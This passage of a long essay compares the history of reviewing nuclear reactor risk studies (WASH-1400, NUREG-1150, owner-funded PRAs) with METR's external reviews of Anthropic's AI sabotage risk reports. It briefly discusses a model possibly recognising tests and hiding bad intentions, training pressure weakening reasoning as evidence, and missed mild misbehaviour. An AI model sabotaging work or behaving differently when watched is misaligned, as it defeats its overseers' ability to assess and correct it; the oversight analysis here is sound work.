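- It no longer regarded the study's numerical estimate of the overall risk of a reactor accident as reliable, and undertook to correct past uses of the risk figures where appropriate.
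- It began checking its earlier letters and statements about the study, including those to Congress, for anything that needed correction.
- It told its staff to go on using parts of the study that had adequate data and sound techniques behind them, and it supported wider use of PRA in regulation.

The NRC also told its staff to send the Lewis report to every known recipient of WASH-1400. Anyone who later asked for the study would also receive the Lewis report and the new statement. Separate instructions limited how the staff could use the study's numbers.

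Some people remembered only the negative parts of the NRC's statement. Taylor (1990), in *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees*, sent the commissioners the findings of a later committee led by Kouts, who had been in Lewis's group. That committee recalled that the NRC had in effect rejected WASH-1400 and directed its staff to avoid the study's methods. The statement does not support the claim about the methods, although staff working under the new limits may well have understood it that way.

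Since 1974, the criticisms had changed less than who received them. In 1974, the regulatory staff sent their comments to Rasmussen, and his team decided which ones to act on. Lewis reported to the commissioners, who had praised the study when it came out but had not done the calculations themselves, and Udall was waiting for their answer.

### Two drafts of NUREG-1150

The NRC allowed much more time for reviews of NUREG-1150 and held them before it published the final version. It issued the first draft in February 1987, and three groups in the United States formally reviewed it. A panel led by William Kastenberg of the University of California, Los Angeles, did the most thorough review, working for the NRC from June 1987 to March 1988. The panellists each wrote a separate section, so they did not have to agree.

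The panel found that the draft was hard to follow and often left out important technical assumptions. An unreasonably short schedule had led to shortcuts and potentially serious omissions. The analysts relied too much on new computer programs they had barely documented or tested, and their procedure for polling experts was seriously flawed.

Some of these complaints resembled those in the Lewis report. But this time the NRC had its contractors redo the study with better data and new analysis, and the contractors changed how they consulted experts. In the final version, *Severe Accident Risks*, the NRC acknowledged that the first round of comments had substantially changed the underlying analyses and the text.

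The second draft came out in 1989, and two more groups reviewed it. The NRC appointed Kouts's committee, and the American Nuclear Society, a professional body, set up its own. Leo LeSage of Argonne National Laboratory chaired the society's group and also sat on Kouts's committee. Kouts's committee also included Kastenberg, Rasmussen, and specialists from Germany, Sweden and Britain. NUREG-1150 was meant to update Rasmussen's earlier study.

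The committee's members worked without pay and questioned the analysts at public meetings. Taylor passed on their admission that they could not repeat the analyses, establish whether the results were complete and correct, or always find out what the analysts had assumed. The contractors had not finished all the supporting documents, and the committee did not comment on those documents.

Within those limits, the committee judged NUREG-1150 a good report and a major step forward. Its criticisms included the following:

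- The expert panels had too many analysts and too few engineers with practical experience.
- The diagrams of how an accident would develop had about 100 branches for each plant, which implied more understanding of the physics than anyone had.
- An expert whose estimate was ten times higher than everyone else's could dominate the average.
- The treatment of human error was still among the weakest parts of the method.

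The committee nevertheless recommended quick publication, and so did the American Nuclear Society's group. The NRC published the study in December 1990 without major reanalysis. Kouts's committee said most of the remaining problems came from gaps in knowledge that more work on the draft could not have filled.

### METR's review of the 2025 pilot

Anthropic has mostly turned to METR for outside review. The first full review covered the 2025 pilot report on sabotage. METR started work on 20 August 2025 and published its assessment on 28 October.

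Besides the uncut report, METR received the Stress-Testing Team's draft review, samples of data from Anthropic's tests and answers to follow-up questions. METR also gave Anthropic a list of assumptions about the model and asked it to confirm each one. One was that METR already knew about any unusual features that would significantly affect the model's dangerous abilities. METR then wanted to check the company's answers for misrepresentation by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked its staff for volunteers and allowed METR to contact them and other employees privately. METR completed only one interview before publishing. It found no substantial inconsistency, but a single interview would be unlikely to expose a company determined to mislead.

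METR uncovered one factual problem by asking about the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Anthropic treats this reasoning as evidence of the model's intentions, but the evidence is weaker if training has rewarded or penalised the model for what it writes there. Anthropic first said that the amount of such training had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found evidence that this might not have been true, and revised parts of the report.

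An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had dealt with many of METR's objections. METR still thought Anthropic was too confident that its tests would have revealed bad intentions, since the model might have recognised that it was being tested. But METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low, and did not consider any remaining issue serious enough to change that conclusion.

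METR also agreed with the cuts to the public version and confirmed that Anthropic had marked every one. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into the new model than into earlier ones.

METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, so Anthropic checked the review before publication. Both sides understood this as a check for confidential information, and Anthropic requested no changes. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with METR and the Stress-Testing Team but did not endorse every concern. They thought more time and discussion would have settled some of the disagreements, but decided to publish without waiting for consensus.

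### Later reviews and the staff survey

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it considered several supporting claims weak without further analysis. Its main doubt was again about the alignment assessment. METR knew of some mild misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more. It also said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident, evidence that a reviewer reporting before release would not have.

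METR published two versions of this review. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the text of 11 February, and a companion document covers a revised text that METR received on 3 March. METR recommended the review of the February text to readers because it assesses the report as Anthropic first wrote it. This improves on the pilot, where readers learned how many issues Anthropic had resolved but not what all of them were.

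METR was much more critical of the section on automated research in Anthropic's company-wide February report. Anthropic had rated the risk as very low, partly because of an internal survey of how its staff used the model. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because it had too few respondents and its questions did not distinguish finely enough between degrees of ability. METR also objected to how Anthropic had framed the survey, since METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

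Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative. This would hardly matter in a large survey, but it can in a small one. In an invented example, a company asks 20 people whether a model could do a researcher's job, and records 20 noes. The company can then be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 14 percent of its staff would say yes. If one of those noes was really a missing answer from someone who would have said yes, the limit rises to about 22 percent.

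METR also objected more broadly that Anthropic's argument was mainly about whether models could fully automate research, when they might speed it up to a dangerous degree well before that. A survey only about full automation could show no change while this was happening.

METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It accepted the rating because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field of research. METR also wrote an updated review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make, and still found the rating inadequately supported.

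METR's reasons for accepting Anthropic's rating applied to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but not to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April, before the review came out. If Anthropic used the same survey for a more capable model, the method would be just as weak, and there might not be months of reassuring public use to make up for it.

### Terms of the four-company assessment

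In a separate project, METR started from its own assessment instead of a company's report. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do and how each company used and monitored them.

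METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which of its confidential information METR could publish. The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

METR described these terms as an improvement on earlier agreements, but not as robust accountability. Any company that had not yet approved the release of its information could withdraw without METR telling the public, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and left. Companies could also remove or anonymise details, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

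METR also admitted that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its decisions. It was reluctant to challenge redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Most careful reviewers would also drop a claim they could not defend, but protecting their access would not normally be the reason.

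METR has also evaluated OpenAI's models. It used a similar list of assumptions for GPT-5, and its *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) mentions a pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. These evaluations tested a model, whereas METR's work on Anthropic's reports examines the company's argument that the risk is low. Google's part in the four-company assessment was not a review of a Google DeepMind risk report either.

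### Access, money and the choice of reviewer

The reviews differed in how long they took and in who decided what to do about the findings.

| Review | Time taken | Who decided what to change |
|---|---|---|
| AEC regulatory staff on the WASH-1400 draft, 1974 | About three months | The study team |
| Lewis group on the final WASH-1400, 1977–78 | Just over a year | The NRC's commissioners |
| Kastenberg panel on the first draft of NUREG-1150, 1987–88 | About nine months | The NRC's research office |
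| Kouts committee on the second draft, 1989–90 | About 14 months | NRC staff, with the commissioners' approval |
| METR on the pilot sabotage report, 2025 | Ten weeks | Anthropic |
| METR on the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, 2026 | About a month | Anthropic |

METR works faster because AI models go out of date quickly. It therefore has less time for interviews and independent checks, and Anthropic has little time to redo its analysis as the NRC did.

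Any persistent reader of WASH-1400 could find the mistake about the river with a few lines of arithmetic. But only a reviewer with private access could question Anthropic's answer about training, so the public depends more on the chosen reviewer now than it did in the 1970s.

An AI company's reviewer depends on the company more than reviewers of WASH-1400 depended on the NRC. A physicist who offended the NRC might have lost a research grant but could still read WASH-1400. If METR offended Anthropic, it might lose access to the unredacted reports and answers to its questions, and it couldn't do the review without them. This would be true even if none of METR's money came from AI companies. Udall could press the NRC to accept critics as reviewers, whereas METR has relied on the companies' voluntary cooperation.

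METR has been willing to call Anthropic's evidence inadequate, so this dependence has not silenced it. Using the same reviewer repeatedly also has advantages, since METR could draw on confidential information from one review in the next. But METR issues a single judgement as an organisation. Von Hippel's footnotes and the separate sections by Kastenberg's panellists showed readers where the experts disagreed, and METR could similarly publish dissenting opinions.

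Someone also has to decide which parts of a report outsiders will examine. METR's reviews have covered sabotage, misalignment and automated research, but not the ratings for chemical and biological weapons. One of those was the February rating that Anthropic later had to correct. A reviewer might also have missed the gap in the filters, but would at least have had a reason to ask where the filters were running.

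Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints members of the company's board and has no financial stake in the company, can request an external review. According to thezvi, it did not request one for the August report, and he urged it to do so next time. METR's review of the misalignment section followed in October. If the Trust commissioned the next review before publication and chose both the reviewers and the sections, Anthropic would still control access to the evidence, but it would no longer choose its own reviewers, and they would report to the Trust rather than to the report's authors.

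## Studies paid for by reactor owners

An electricity company that commissions a PRA of its own reactor has much the same conflict of interest as Anthropic does when it estimates the risks of its own models. A high estimate could force the company to spend money on the plant or even close it. Two of the most ambitious early studies paid for by owners covered Zion, near Chicago, and Indian Point, about 35 miles north of New York City. The NRC paid Sandia National Laboratories to check both studies, and Sandia's reviews show how much the estimates changed after outsiders examined them.

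### Why the owners commissioned them

In September 1979, six months after the accident at Three Mile Island, the Union of Concerned Scientists petitioned the NRC to shut down Indian Point's units 2 and 3. The NRC granted the petition in part and denied it in part in February 1980. The commissioners were most worried about how many people lived near the plant. In 1981 they appointed a board to hold hearings on the risk. *Indian Point Special Proceeding* (Plaine, 1983) traces these hearings back to the 1979 petition.

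Consolidated Edison, which owned unit 2, and the Power Authority of the State of New York, which owned unit 3, began a joint risk study in January 1980. According to GAO's *Response To Specific Questions On The Indian Point Probabilistic Safety Study* (1983), a review by Congress's audit office, they did so mainly because the NRC and interest groups were asking about the plant's risk. The study later played a major part in the hearings.

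The owners, the Power Authority of the State of New York and Con Edison, hired Pickard, Lowe and Garrick, a consulting firm that also carried out the Zion study for Commonwealth Edison. They also hired Westinghouse, which had supplied the reactors' steam systems and turbines and was therefore helping to judge its own equipment. More than 50 specialists worked on the project for about two years. The *Indian Point Probabilistic Safety Study* (1982) ran to about 6,000 pages in twelve volumes, and the owners sent it to the NRC in March of that year. Commonwealth Edison had finished the Zion study the previous September.

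### Earthquakes, fires and wind

Most earlier PRAs had concentrated on faults that begin inside the plant. The Indian Point analysts also calculated the effects of earthquakes, fires, floods, high winds, aircraft crashes and fragments from a broken turbine. Their mean estimate for unit 2 was one core melt in 2,100 reactor-years. Fires contributed 43 percent of that frequency, earthquakes 30 percent and wind 9 percent. Without those three causes, the estimate would have been about one in 12,000.

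Unit 3 stands beside unit 2, but its mean estimate was only one in 5,300, mostly from leaks of cooling water. Unit 2's estimate was higher partly because soil packed against one side of its containment made the building more vulnerable to earthquakes, and its control room was also more likely to fail in one.

The owners were fairly candid about the chance of a core melt. Their median estimate for unit 2, one in 2,500 reactor-years, was eight times the frequency in WASH-1400. However, their argument for safety depended more on the containment than on preventing a melt. Their best estimate for an accident at unit 2 that killed anyone soon afterward was one in 17 million reactor-years, so only about one core melt in 7,000 would cause such deaths. A company that expects its containment to hold has less reason to understate the chance of a melt.

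### What Sandia changed

The NRC's reviewers arrived at higher core melt frequencies for all of these reactors.

| Reactor | Owner's mean, per reactor-year | NRC or Sandia estimate | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zion, excluding fires | 1 in 19,000 | 1 in 2,700 | 7 times |
| Indian Point 2 | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 times |
| Indian Point 3 | 1 in 5,300 | 1 in 1,500 | 3.5 times |

The Zion figures come from adding up the accident categories in the review that Sandia published in 1984. Berry, Brisbin and colleagues, in *Review and Evaluation of the Zion Probabilistic Safety Study*, traced most of the increase to component cooling water, a circuit that carries heat away from pumps and other equipment. The owner's analysts had assumed that the emergency pumps could run without it. Commonwealth Edison later told the NRC that the pumps would fail "in a short period of time". The reviewers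 then worked out what would happen:

1. The plant loses component cooling water.
2. The two charging pumps, which send cool water to the seals on the reactor's main circulation pumps, overheat one after the other within about 10 minutes.
3. About 30 minutes after the seals lose their cooling, all four fail and leak up to 1,200 gallons of reactor water a minute.
4. The safety injection pumps start up to replace the water, but they need the same cooling and fail about five minutes later.
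5. Unless someone restores cooling to the injection pumps in about 45 minutes, the core melts.

Berry and colleagues put the frequency of this sequence at about 2 in 10,000 reactor-years, nearly four times the owner's total for all accidents. The sequence is a severe common cause failure because losing one system both starts the leak and disables the pumps that should make up for it. The reviewers knew how quickly the charging pumps would overheat because Con Edison had told them about similar pumps during the Indian Point review.

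The Indian Point study left out the event that Sandia judged to be the leading contributor to core melt at unit 3, a broken pipe in the component cooling water system. The Zion study, by the same consultants, had left it out too. The Indian Point study did include an "other" category for accidents nobody had imagined, but its analysts gave this category a low probability. They reasoned that such accidents could not have happened yet, or they would already have been on the list. The probability they chose was far too low to cover the broken pipe.

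Sandia also found that the study had counted a design fix that the owners had not made. During the study, the owners identified five potential design problems and decided to fix them, and the analysts calculated the risk as if all five fixes were in place. The owners then postponed one that would have helped prevent accidents in which the reactor fails to shut down. Without it, the expected frequency of core melts from such accidents was about 17 times the study's estimate at unit 2 and about 23 times at unit 3. Anthropic's February rating for biological weapons had a similar flaw, because the company had not accounted for the chats on which its filters were not running.

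In one case, Sandia gave the owner the same kind of credit. Zion's procedures included no test of the system that cools the pump rooms. After plant staff promised to add one, Berry and colleagues assumed that it was in place. They calculated that without the test, the core melt frequency could conceivably be 50 times higher, though only on pessimistic assumptions about how the operators would respond.

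These corrections should be judged against how much analysts normally disagree. The NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) Reference Document*, published in 1984, warned that analysts' estimates of core melt frequency could easily differ by a factor of three or more even if they agreed on data and assumptions. The changes at Indian Point were about that size, but the change at Zion was much larger. Sandia was also looking for omissions, and correcting those tends to raise an estimate. It made some corrections that lowered the estimates too, for instance by giving Zion credit for restoring its main supply of water to the steam generators after a shutdown. It called the Zion study as a whole "comprehensive and competent".

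Commonwealth Edison and its consultants still disagreed with parts of the review, and Sandia printed their objections with its replies. One dispute was over how many cooling pumps the plant needed in an emergency. Berry and colleagues tried the owner's preferred assumptions and got about the same result.

### The Indian Point hearings

The owners of unit 3 were 90 percent confident that core melts would be no more frequent than one in 1,800 reactor-years. The NRC's own estimate was above that limit, but its staff did not consider the difference significant because the owners had stated too narrow a range. This was generous, because a range wide enough to include both figures would also include much higher ones, making the study weaker evidence that the plant was safe.

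Sandia thought hurricanes were 20 times more likely to cause a core melt at unit 2 than the owners had estimated. GAO reports that other NRC reviewers called this difference "modest in an absolute sense", given how uncertain the calculation was.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, the New York Public Interest Research Group, Friends of the Earth and the Audubon Society opposed the plant at the hearings, but none of them could afford a PRA of its own. They planned instead to attack the method and a few specific flaws. They objected that the study left out sabotage, although a plant so close to New York might be an attractive target. The NRC replied that nobody could estimate the likelihood of sabotage, so no PRA had included it. The groups also argued that the analysts' judgements were arbitrary wherever the plant had supplied little data.

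The hearing board sent its recommendations to the commissioners on 24 October 1983. According to Con Edison (1984), the board unanimously concluded that the reactors posed no undue risk to the public. But the majority thought a low probability was not enough, and advised the commissioners to take into account what a severe accident could do at sites like Indian Point and Zion and to require lower risk where the potential consequences were greater. The board's chairman, James Gleason, dissented from part of the recommendations, and the NRC invited the parties to comment on his dissent.

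The commissioners had trouble with the study too. At one meeting, the NRC's staff explained its techniques to them and how uncertain its results were. The commissioners let both reactors keep running, and the plant did not close until 2021.

### The Individual Plant Examinations

In 1988 the NRC's Generic Letter 88-20 extended this kind of self-examination to the whole industry. Every owner had to look for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident. The owner then had to submit an Individual Plant Examination describing the most important accident sequences, how the containment would respond, and any planned improvements. The NRC did not require a PRA, but by 1994 it wrote that essentially all owners were doing one. A follow-up programme covered fires, earthquakes and other external events.

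The results varied widely from plant to plant. In NUREG-1560, its 1996 summary of the examinations, the NRC attributed part of the variation to real differences in design, especially in support systems such as electric power and cooling water. It attributed the rest to analysts' different modelling assumptions and data, including different rates of human error.

Reactor owners defined core damage in different ways. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (Lochbaum, 2000) quotes NUREG-1560, which reports that some owners based it on the water level in the reactor vessel, and others on the temperature or oxidation of the metal around the fuel. The water falls before the metal overheats, so if operators restored cooling at the last moment, one owner could count the accident as core damage and another could count it as a success.

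David Lochbaum, the nuclear safety engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, compared the examinations of nearly identical plants to separate the effect of the analysts from that of the design. His best example was Callaway in Missouri and Wolf Creek in Kansas, which Westinghouse had built from the same blueprints. At Callaway, the most likely cause of core damage was a broken pipe that flooded Room 3101, which was full of electrical equipment. Wolf Creek had the same room with the same kind of equipment, but its owner calculated that a flood there was ten times less likely to damage the core. A small leak of cooling water ranked fifth among the causes of core damage at Callaway and eighteenth at Wolf Creek, where it was supposedly 20 times less likely to damage the core.

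Differences this large in the ranking are more damaging than differences in the total, because engineers often defended PRA by saying that it showed them where a plant was weakest even if its final number was unreliable. The owners of two identical plants had also reached different conclusions about where their plants were weakest.

Lochbaum's other comparisons are less convincing. The calculated core damage frequency at Indian Point 3 was 27 percent higher than at unit 2, which is a small difference for a PRA. The owner of unit 3 explained that the two companies had used different methods. One used large event trees and small fault trees, and the other used small event trees and large fault trees.

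The Tennessee Valley Authority owned two Tennessee plants of similar design, Sequoyah and Watts Bar. It first estimated one core damage accident in 3,030 reactor-years at Watts Bar, nearly nine times the frequency at Sequoyah, and later revised this to one in 12,500. Lochbaum implied that the company had lowered the estimate without justification. He may have been right, but he did not describe what the company had changed, and some revisions are genuine, such as Commonwealth Edison's late correction about its pumps.

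The examinations did lead owners to improve their plants. Owners reported hundreds of changes, some made and others planned, such as additional sources of emergency power, more heat-resistant pump seals and new procedures for using fire hoses to supply water. At Zion, however, the improvements were slow. Sandia had identified the cooling water problem by 1984. According to the NRC, Commonwealth Edison committed to changes only after NUREG-1150 again found the problem important, and those changes would make certain important accident sequences less frequent.

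### The critique of 2000

By the time Lochbaum published his critique, the NRC had begun to relax some testing and inspection rules based on these calculations. He argued that the calculations were too optimistic to justify these changes because they assumed a plant with no flaws. Owners' analysts assumed that plants complied with all regulations, yet owners reported 1,473 violations in 1997. They also assumed that the designs were sound, although the NRC had recorded 3,540 design errors in the ten years to 1994, nearly one a day. They assumed that equipment did not wear out with age and that the reactor vessel could never break.

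These counts show that the assumptions were false, but not how much those assumptions distorted the results. Lochbaum did not separate violations that could disable a safeguard from those that could not. Analysts also take many failure rates from operating records, which already include faults caused by poor design or wear. The NRC had made this argument about design errors in 1984, but only for equipment that fails fairly often. It conceded that for rare failures, design errors were probably missing from the data and their effect on the estimates was unclear.

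The NRC's research director, Ashok Thadani, made a similar concession in January 1999, when the agency's chairman asked him about design failures during a presentation by Lochbaum. He agreed that risk assessments did not deal with them and called this a recognised weakness. He said a design failure was a blunder rather than a random event, and that analysts could not treat it as a matter of probability because a plant either had one or did not. Analysts can, however, assign a probability to something that is already true or false if they do not know which, as Anthropic has to do when it asks whether one of its models has a hidden flaw.

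Lochbaum's strongest evidence concerned the backup system that shuts down a boiling-water reactor if the control rods fail. It pumps a liquid into the reactor that absorbs neutrons. Pennsylvania Power & Light, which owned the Susquehanna plant, calculated that this system would fail once in 16,666 attempts. With 35 such reactors, each testing the system between once a month and once a quarter, there should have been one failure somewhere in the country every 40 to 119 years. In a cursory search, Lochbaum found three reports within 20 months:

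- In December 1996, both pumps were inoperable at the FitzPatrick plant in New York.
- In January 1998, the owner of Susquehanna itself reported the same problem.
- In August 1998, workers dismantling the Big Rock Point plant in Michigan found the system's discharge pipe severed. The system had been useless for 13 to 18 years.

A pump is "inoperable" if it does not meet the NRC's requirements, so an inoperable pump might still have worked in an emergency. But the severed pipe could not have worked, and years of routine testing had not revealed the damage. The owner's figure was almost certainly too low for the fleet as a whole.

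Lochbaum's remaining complaints were about standards and access. In 1998 the NRC had acknowledged that it had neither written a formal standard for PRAs nor endorsed one from the industry. The public could read the original examinations, but they dated from the early 1990s. Owners updated their calculations when they modified a plant, but few submitted the new versions to the NRC. Lochbaum wanted a minimum standard, regular updates, publication, and inspections to check that owners had complied. Until these were in place, he thought the NRC should not use the results to decide what was acceptable.

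### The 2002 standard and peer review

GAO had reported the same lack of standards in 1983. It warned that analysts free to choose their own methods could choose ones that gave the answer they wanted, and that even honest analysts would lose some credibility as a result. The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety thought at the time that firm rules would be premature. Specialists also feared that a standard would discourage better methods and lock in ones that did not suit every plant.

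Nearly twenty years later, in 2002, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a standard for reactor PRAs. It listed detailed requirements for each part of the analysis, from choosing initiating events to modeling human error, and gave a common definition of core damage. Many requirements had three levels of quality, so that owners could match the analysis to the decision it was meant to support. The standard mostly specified what analysts had to do and let them decide how, which met the earlier objection but allowed two competent teams to get different answers.

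The first edition covered accidents that began inside a plant running at power, and left fires and earthquakes to later standards. At Indian Point 2, those two causes had made up nearly three-quarters of the owners' estimate.

The standard also required peer review. In the late 1990s the industry had started sending teams to check owners' PRAs. A typical team of engineers from other plants, reactor vendors and consulting firms spent about a week on the model and left the owner a list of findings to resolve. In 2004 the NRC issued Regulatory Guide 1.200 for trial use. It endorsed the ASME standard with some reservations and explained how an owner could show that its PRA was good enough for a regulatory decision. If a PRA met the standard and had passed peer review, the NRC's staff did not need to examine the whole model again and could concentrate on the assumptions that mattered to the decision.

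These measures answered some of Lochbaum's criticisms. A team that knew Callaway could now ask Wolf Creek's owner why a flood in the same room was so much less dangerous. But the standard did not require owners to publish their models, and the reviewers worked in the industry they were reviewing. An engineer who harshly criticized another company's study might have to defend his own the following year. Reviewing a study on paper also cannot establish the condition of the plant. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse in Ohio discovered a deep hole in the head of the reactor vessel, the part that analysts had assumed would not fail.

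A later comparison suggests that owners and the NRC still disagreed widely about risk. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (Lochbaum, 2017) compares the industry's and the NRC's risk estimates for ten serious safety violations since 2000. The industry's estimates averaged 12.7 percent of the NRC's, and the closest was half. For the ten most serious events between 1969 and 1979, the average had been 11.8 percent. Lochbaum concluded that decades of better methods and data had barely narrowed the gap.

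His own figures show more progress than that. The earlier ten included Three Mile Island, where the core had melted, so both sides put the risk at 100 percent. For the other nine, the industry's average was about 2 percent of the NRC's figure, so the gap shrank from about fiftyfold to eightfold.

The way Lochbaum picked his cases also exaggerates the gap. He chose events that the NRC had rated as serious, and these will include some whose risk it had overestimated. A second set of estimates would therefore tend to be lower even if neither side was biased. This does not as easily explain why the industry's figure was never the higher one. In these cases the owner was disputing a violation that could bring more inspections and bad publicity, so it had a strong reason to argue for a low number.

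Owner studies were therefore most trustworthy when engineers used them to find weaknesses in a plant, particularly if a well-funded outsider reviewed them afterward. The standard and the peer reviews made the studies more consistent and easier to check, but did much less to make an owner's final risk estimate reliable in a dispute where the owner had something to lose.

### Standards for AI risk reports

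AI companies have no technical standard comparable to ASME's. The standards organisation ISO has published requirements for managing AI, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has a voluntary framework for AI risk, but neither specifies how to estimate the chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe. The European Union's code of practice comes closer, because it lists what a company must cover in its safety report on a model. It requires the company to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but lets the company give these estimates in words or numbers and set its own criteria for acceptable risk.

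Without a standard, reviewers have to argue about the quality of evidence case by case, as METR did over Anthropic's staff survey. A standard for such surveys could specify how many people a company must ask and how it should treat missing answers.

AI companies would find the nuclear industry's peer review harder to copy. Most electricity companies in the 1990s served separate territories, so they lost little by showing another company's engineer how their pumps worked. Anthropic and OpenAI compete for the same customers, and a reviewer would often need the details they most want to keep from each other.

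A common definition of the harm would be easier to agree on. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's law sets a much lower threshold for catastrophic risk, at 50 deaths or $1 billion, and Anthropic's policy gives no figure. If OpenAI and Anthropic both rated a risk as "low", they could be estimating the likelihood of very different events, as reactor owners did when each chose its own definition of core damage.

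## What decisions the estimate may support

A PRA can be good enough for one decision but not for another. An owner choosing which of two pumps to improve only needs to know which one matters more. A regulator deciding whether the plant is safe needs to know how often the core will melt, which is much harder to calculate. The NRC wrote this distinction into its rules in January 1979, when it rejected WASH-1400's overall risk estimate, and PRA later returned to regulatory use largely on that basis.

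### The 1979 staff instructions

Hendrie sent Congress the NRC's instructions to its staff along with the policy statement on WASH-1400. The instructions allowed the staff to use PRA to estimate the relative importance of different accident sequences, provided the sequences were similar enough that poor data would not spoil the comparison. The staff could estimate the absolute probability that a subsystem would fail only if they had adequate data and either quantified the uncertainty or could support a cautious analysis.

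The NRC did not allow the probabilities in WASH-1400 to be "the principal basis for any regulatory decision". Its staff could still use them to compare alternative designs or requirements if it took the Lewis group's criticisms into account. The staff could not use the study's model of accident consequences as the basis for licensing a particular site until the model had been refined and tested.

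The NRC also said PRA was well suited to evaluating problems common to many plants, new and existing requirements, and new designs, and to setting priorities for research and inspection. It ordered a review of past and pending licensing decisions to see how much they had relied on WASH-1400.

Relative comparisons are more reliable than absolute estimates because some errors cancel out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a study estimates the frequency of accident A at 30 in a million reactor-years and accident B at 3 in a million. Both depend on pumps that fail five times as often as the analysts assumed, so the true figures are 150 and 15. Accident A is still ten times as frequent as B, and an owner who dealt with it first made the right choice. But the true total is 165 in a million, not 33. If the regulator's limit is 100 in a million, a plant that exceeds it would have appeared to comply.

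The errors do not cancel if the pumps matter only to accident B, or if the analysts missed a third accident that is worse than both. So rankings can also be wrong, as the conflicting results for the same flood at Callaway and Wolf Creek suggest.

The instructions permitted many uses of PRA, but they discouraged the staff from using it. K. N. Fleming, a consultant with long experience of PRA, reviewed its use for the NRC's advisory committee in *Issues and Recommendations for Advancement of PRA Technology in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2003). In his view, the 1979 statement "pretty much put PRA out of business" as a way of settling licensing questions. Some plant owners kept using it for their own purposes. Northeast Utilities, which ran the Millstone and Connecticut Yankee plants, used its studies to decide which improvements to pay for, and set its own limits on running a plant when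 the calculated core damage frequency was too high.

### Safety goals and Regulatory Guide 1.174

Until the 1980s the NRC had not officially said how low the risk had to be. It adopted safety goals in August 1986, after a trial period. Two of them are qualitative: people living near a plant should bear no significant additional risk to life and health, and the risk to society should be no greater than that from other practical ways of generating electricity.

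Two numerical objectives make these goals more definite. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of dying soon after a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk of dying in all other accidents. About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, so this limit is 5 in ten million a year. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk from all other causes, or about 2 in a million a year. For everyday use, the NRC later adopted a simpler benchmark, a core damage frequency of one in 10,000 reactor-years.

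The goals were targets for the NRC's regulations as a whole. A plant that met them still had to obey every rule, and one that missed them did not automatically lose its licence.

The 1995 policy statement called for the staff to use PRA more widely, but as a complement to the older engineering rules and layers of defence. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel 2016) describes the resulting practice as a combination of calculated probabilities and engineering judgement. Regulatory Guide 1.174, issued in 1998, explained how an owner could use a PRA to support a change to its licence.

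| Calculated increase in core damage frequency | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million per reactor-year | Considers it, usually without asking for the plant's total |
| Between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 | Considers it if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

The guide has a second set of limits, ten times lower, for accidents that release a large amount of radioactive material before people nearby can evacuate. Owners have to compare mean values with these limits, so wide uncertainty makes the limits harder to meet. The limits are deliberately approximate, and requests near one of them get more scrutiny.

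Besides having a small enough risk estimate, the change must comply with existing regulations, unless the owner is openly asking for an exemption. It must preserve the layers of defence and leave sufficient safety margins, and the owner must monitor what happens afterward.

Suppose an owner wants more time to repair a backup diesel generator while the reactor keeps running, and the PRA shows that this would raise core damage frequency from 40 to 44 in a million. The request passes the numerical test because the increase of 4 in a million is in the middle band and the total is below 100 in a million. The NRC would still ask whether the plant had another source of power during the repair.

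Basing the test on an increase removes some errors. If the study left out earthquakes, and the generator makes no difference in an earthquake, the totals before and after the change are wrong by the same amount, so the increase is still correct. But if generators fail five times as often as the study assumed, the true increase could be 20 in a million, twice the upper limit. The conditions about layers and margins protect the plant against mistakes like this, which the calculation cannot reveal.

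The NRC staff and industry representatives whom Fleming interviewed broadly agreed that the guide had improved safety and reduced unnecessary work. Most owners, for instance, had replaced their standard pipe weld inspection programme with one that focused on the welds that mattered most to risk.

PRA could also expose a danger in something the old rules allowed. The owner of Callaway wanted to repair damaged steam generator tubes by a new method that met every existing requirement. NRC staff examined how the repaired tubes would behave in a severe accident, which the rules did not cover, and found that they might fail and let radioactive material bypass the containment. The estimated increase in risk was high enough to warrant more management attention under the guide, and the staff disagreed about whether to grant the request.

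### The hole at Davis-Besse

In 2001, inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks in the nozzles that carry the control rod mechanisms through the lid of the reactor vessel. If a nozzle broke off, reactor water would pour out through the hole. The NRC asked owners of similar plants to check their nozzles, and wanted the most vulnerable plants to do so by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse in Ohio, asked to wait until March 2002, when it planned to shut the plant for refuelling.

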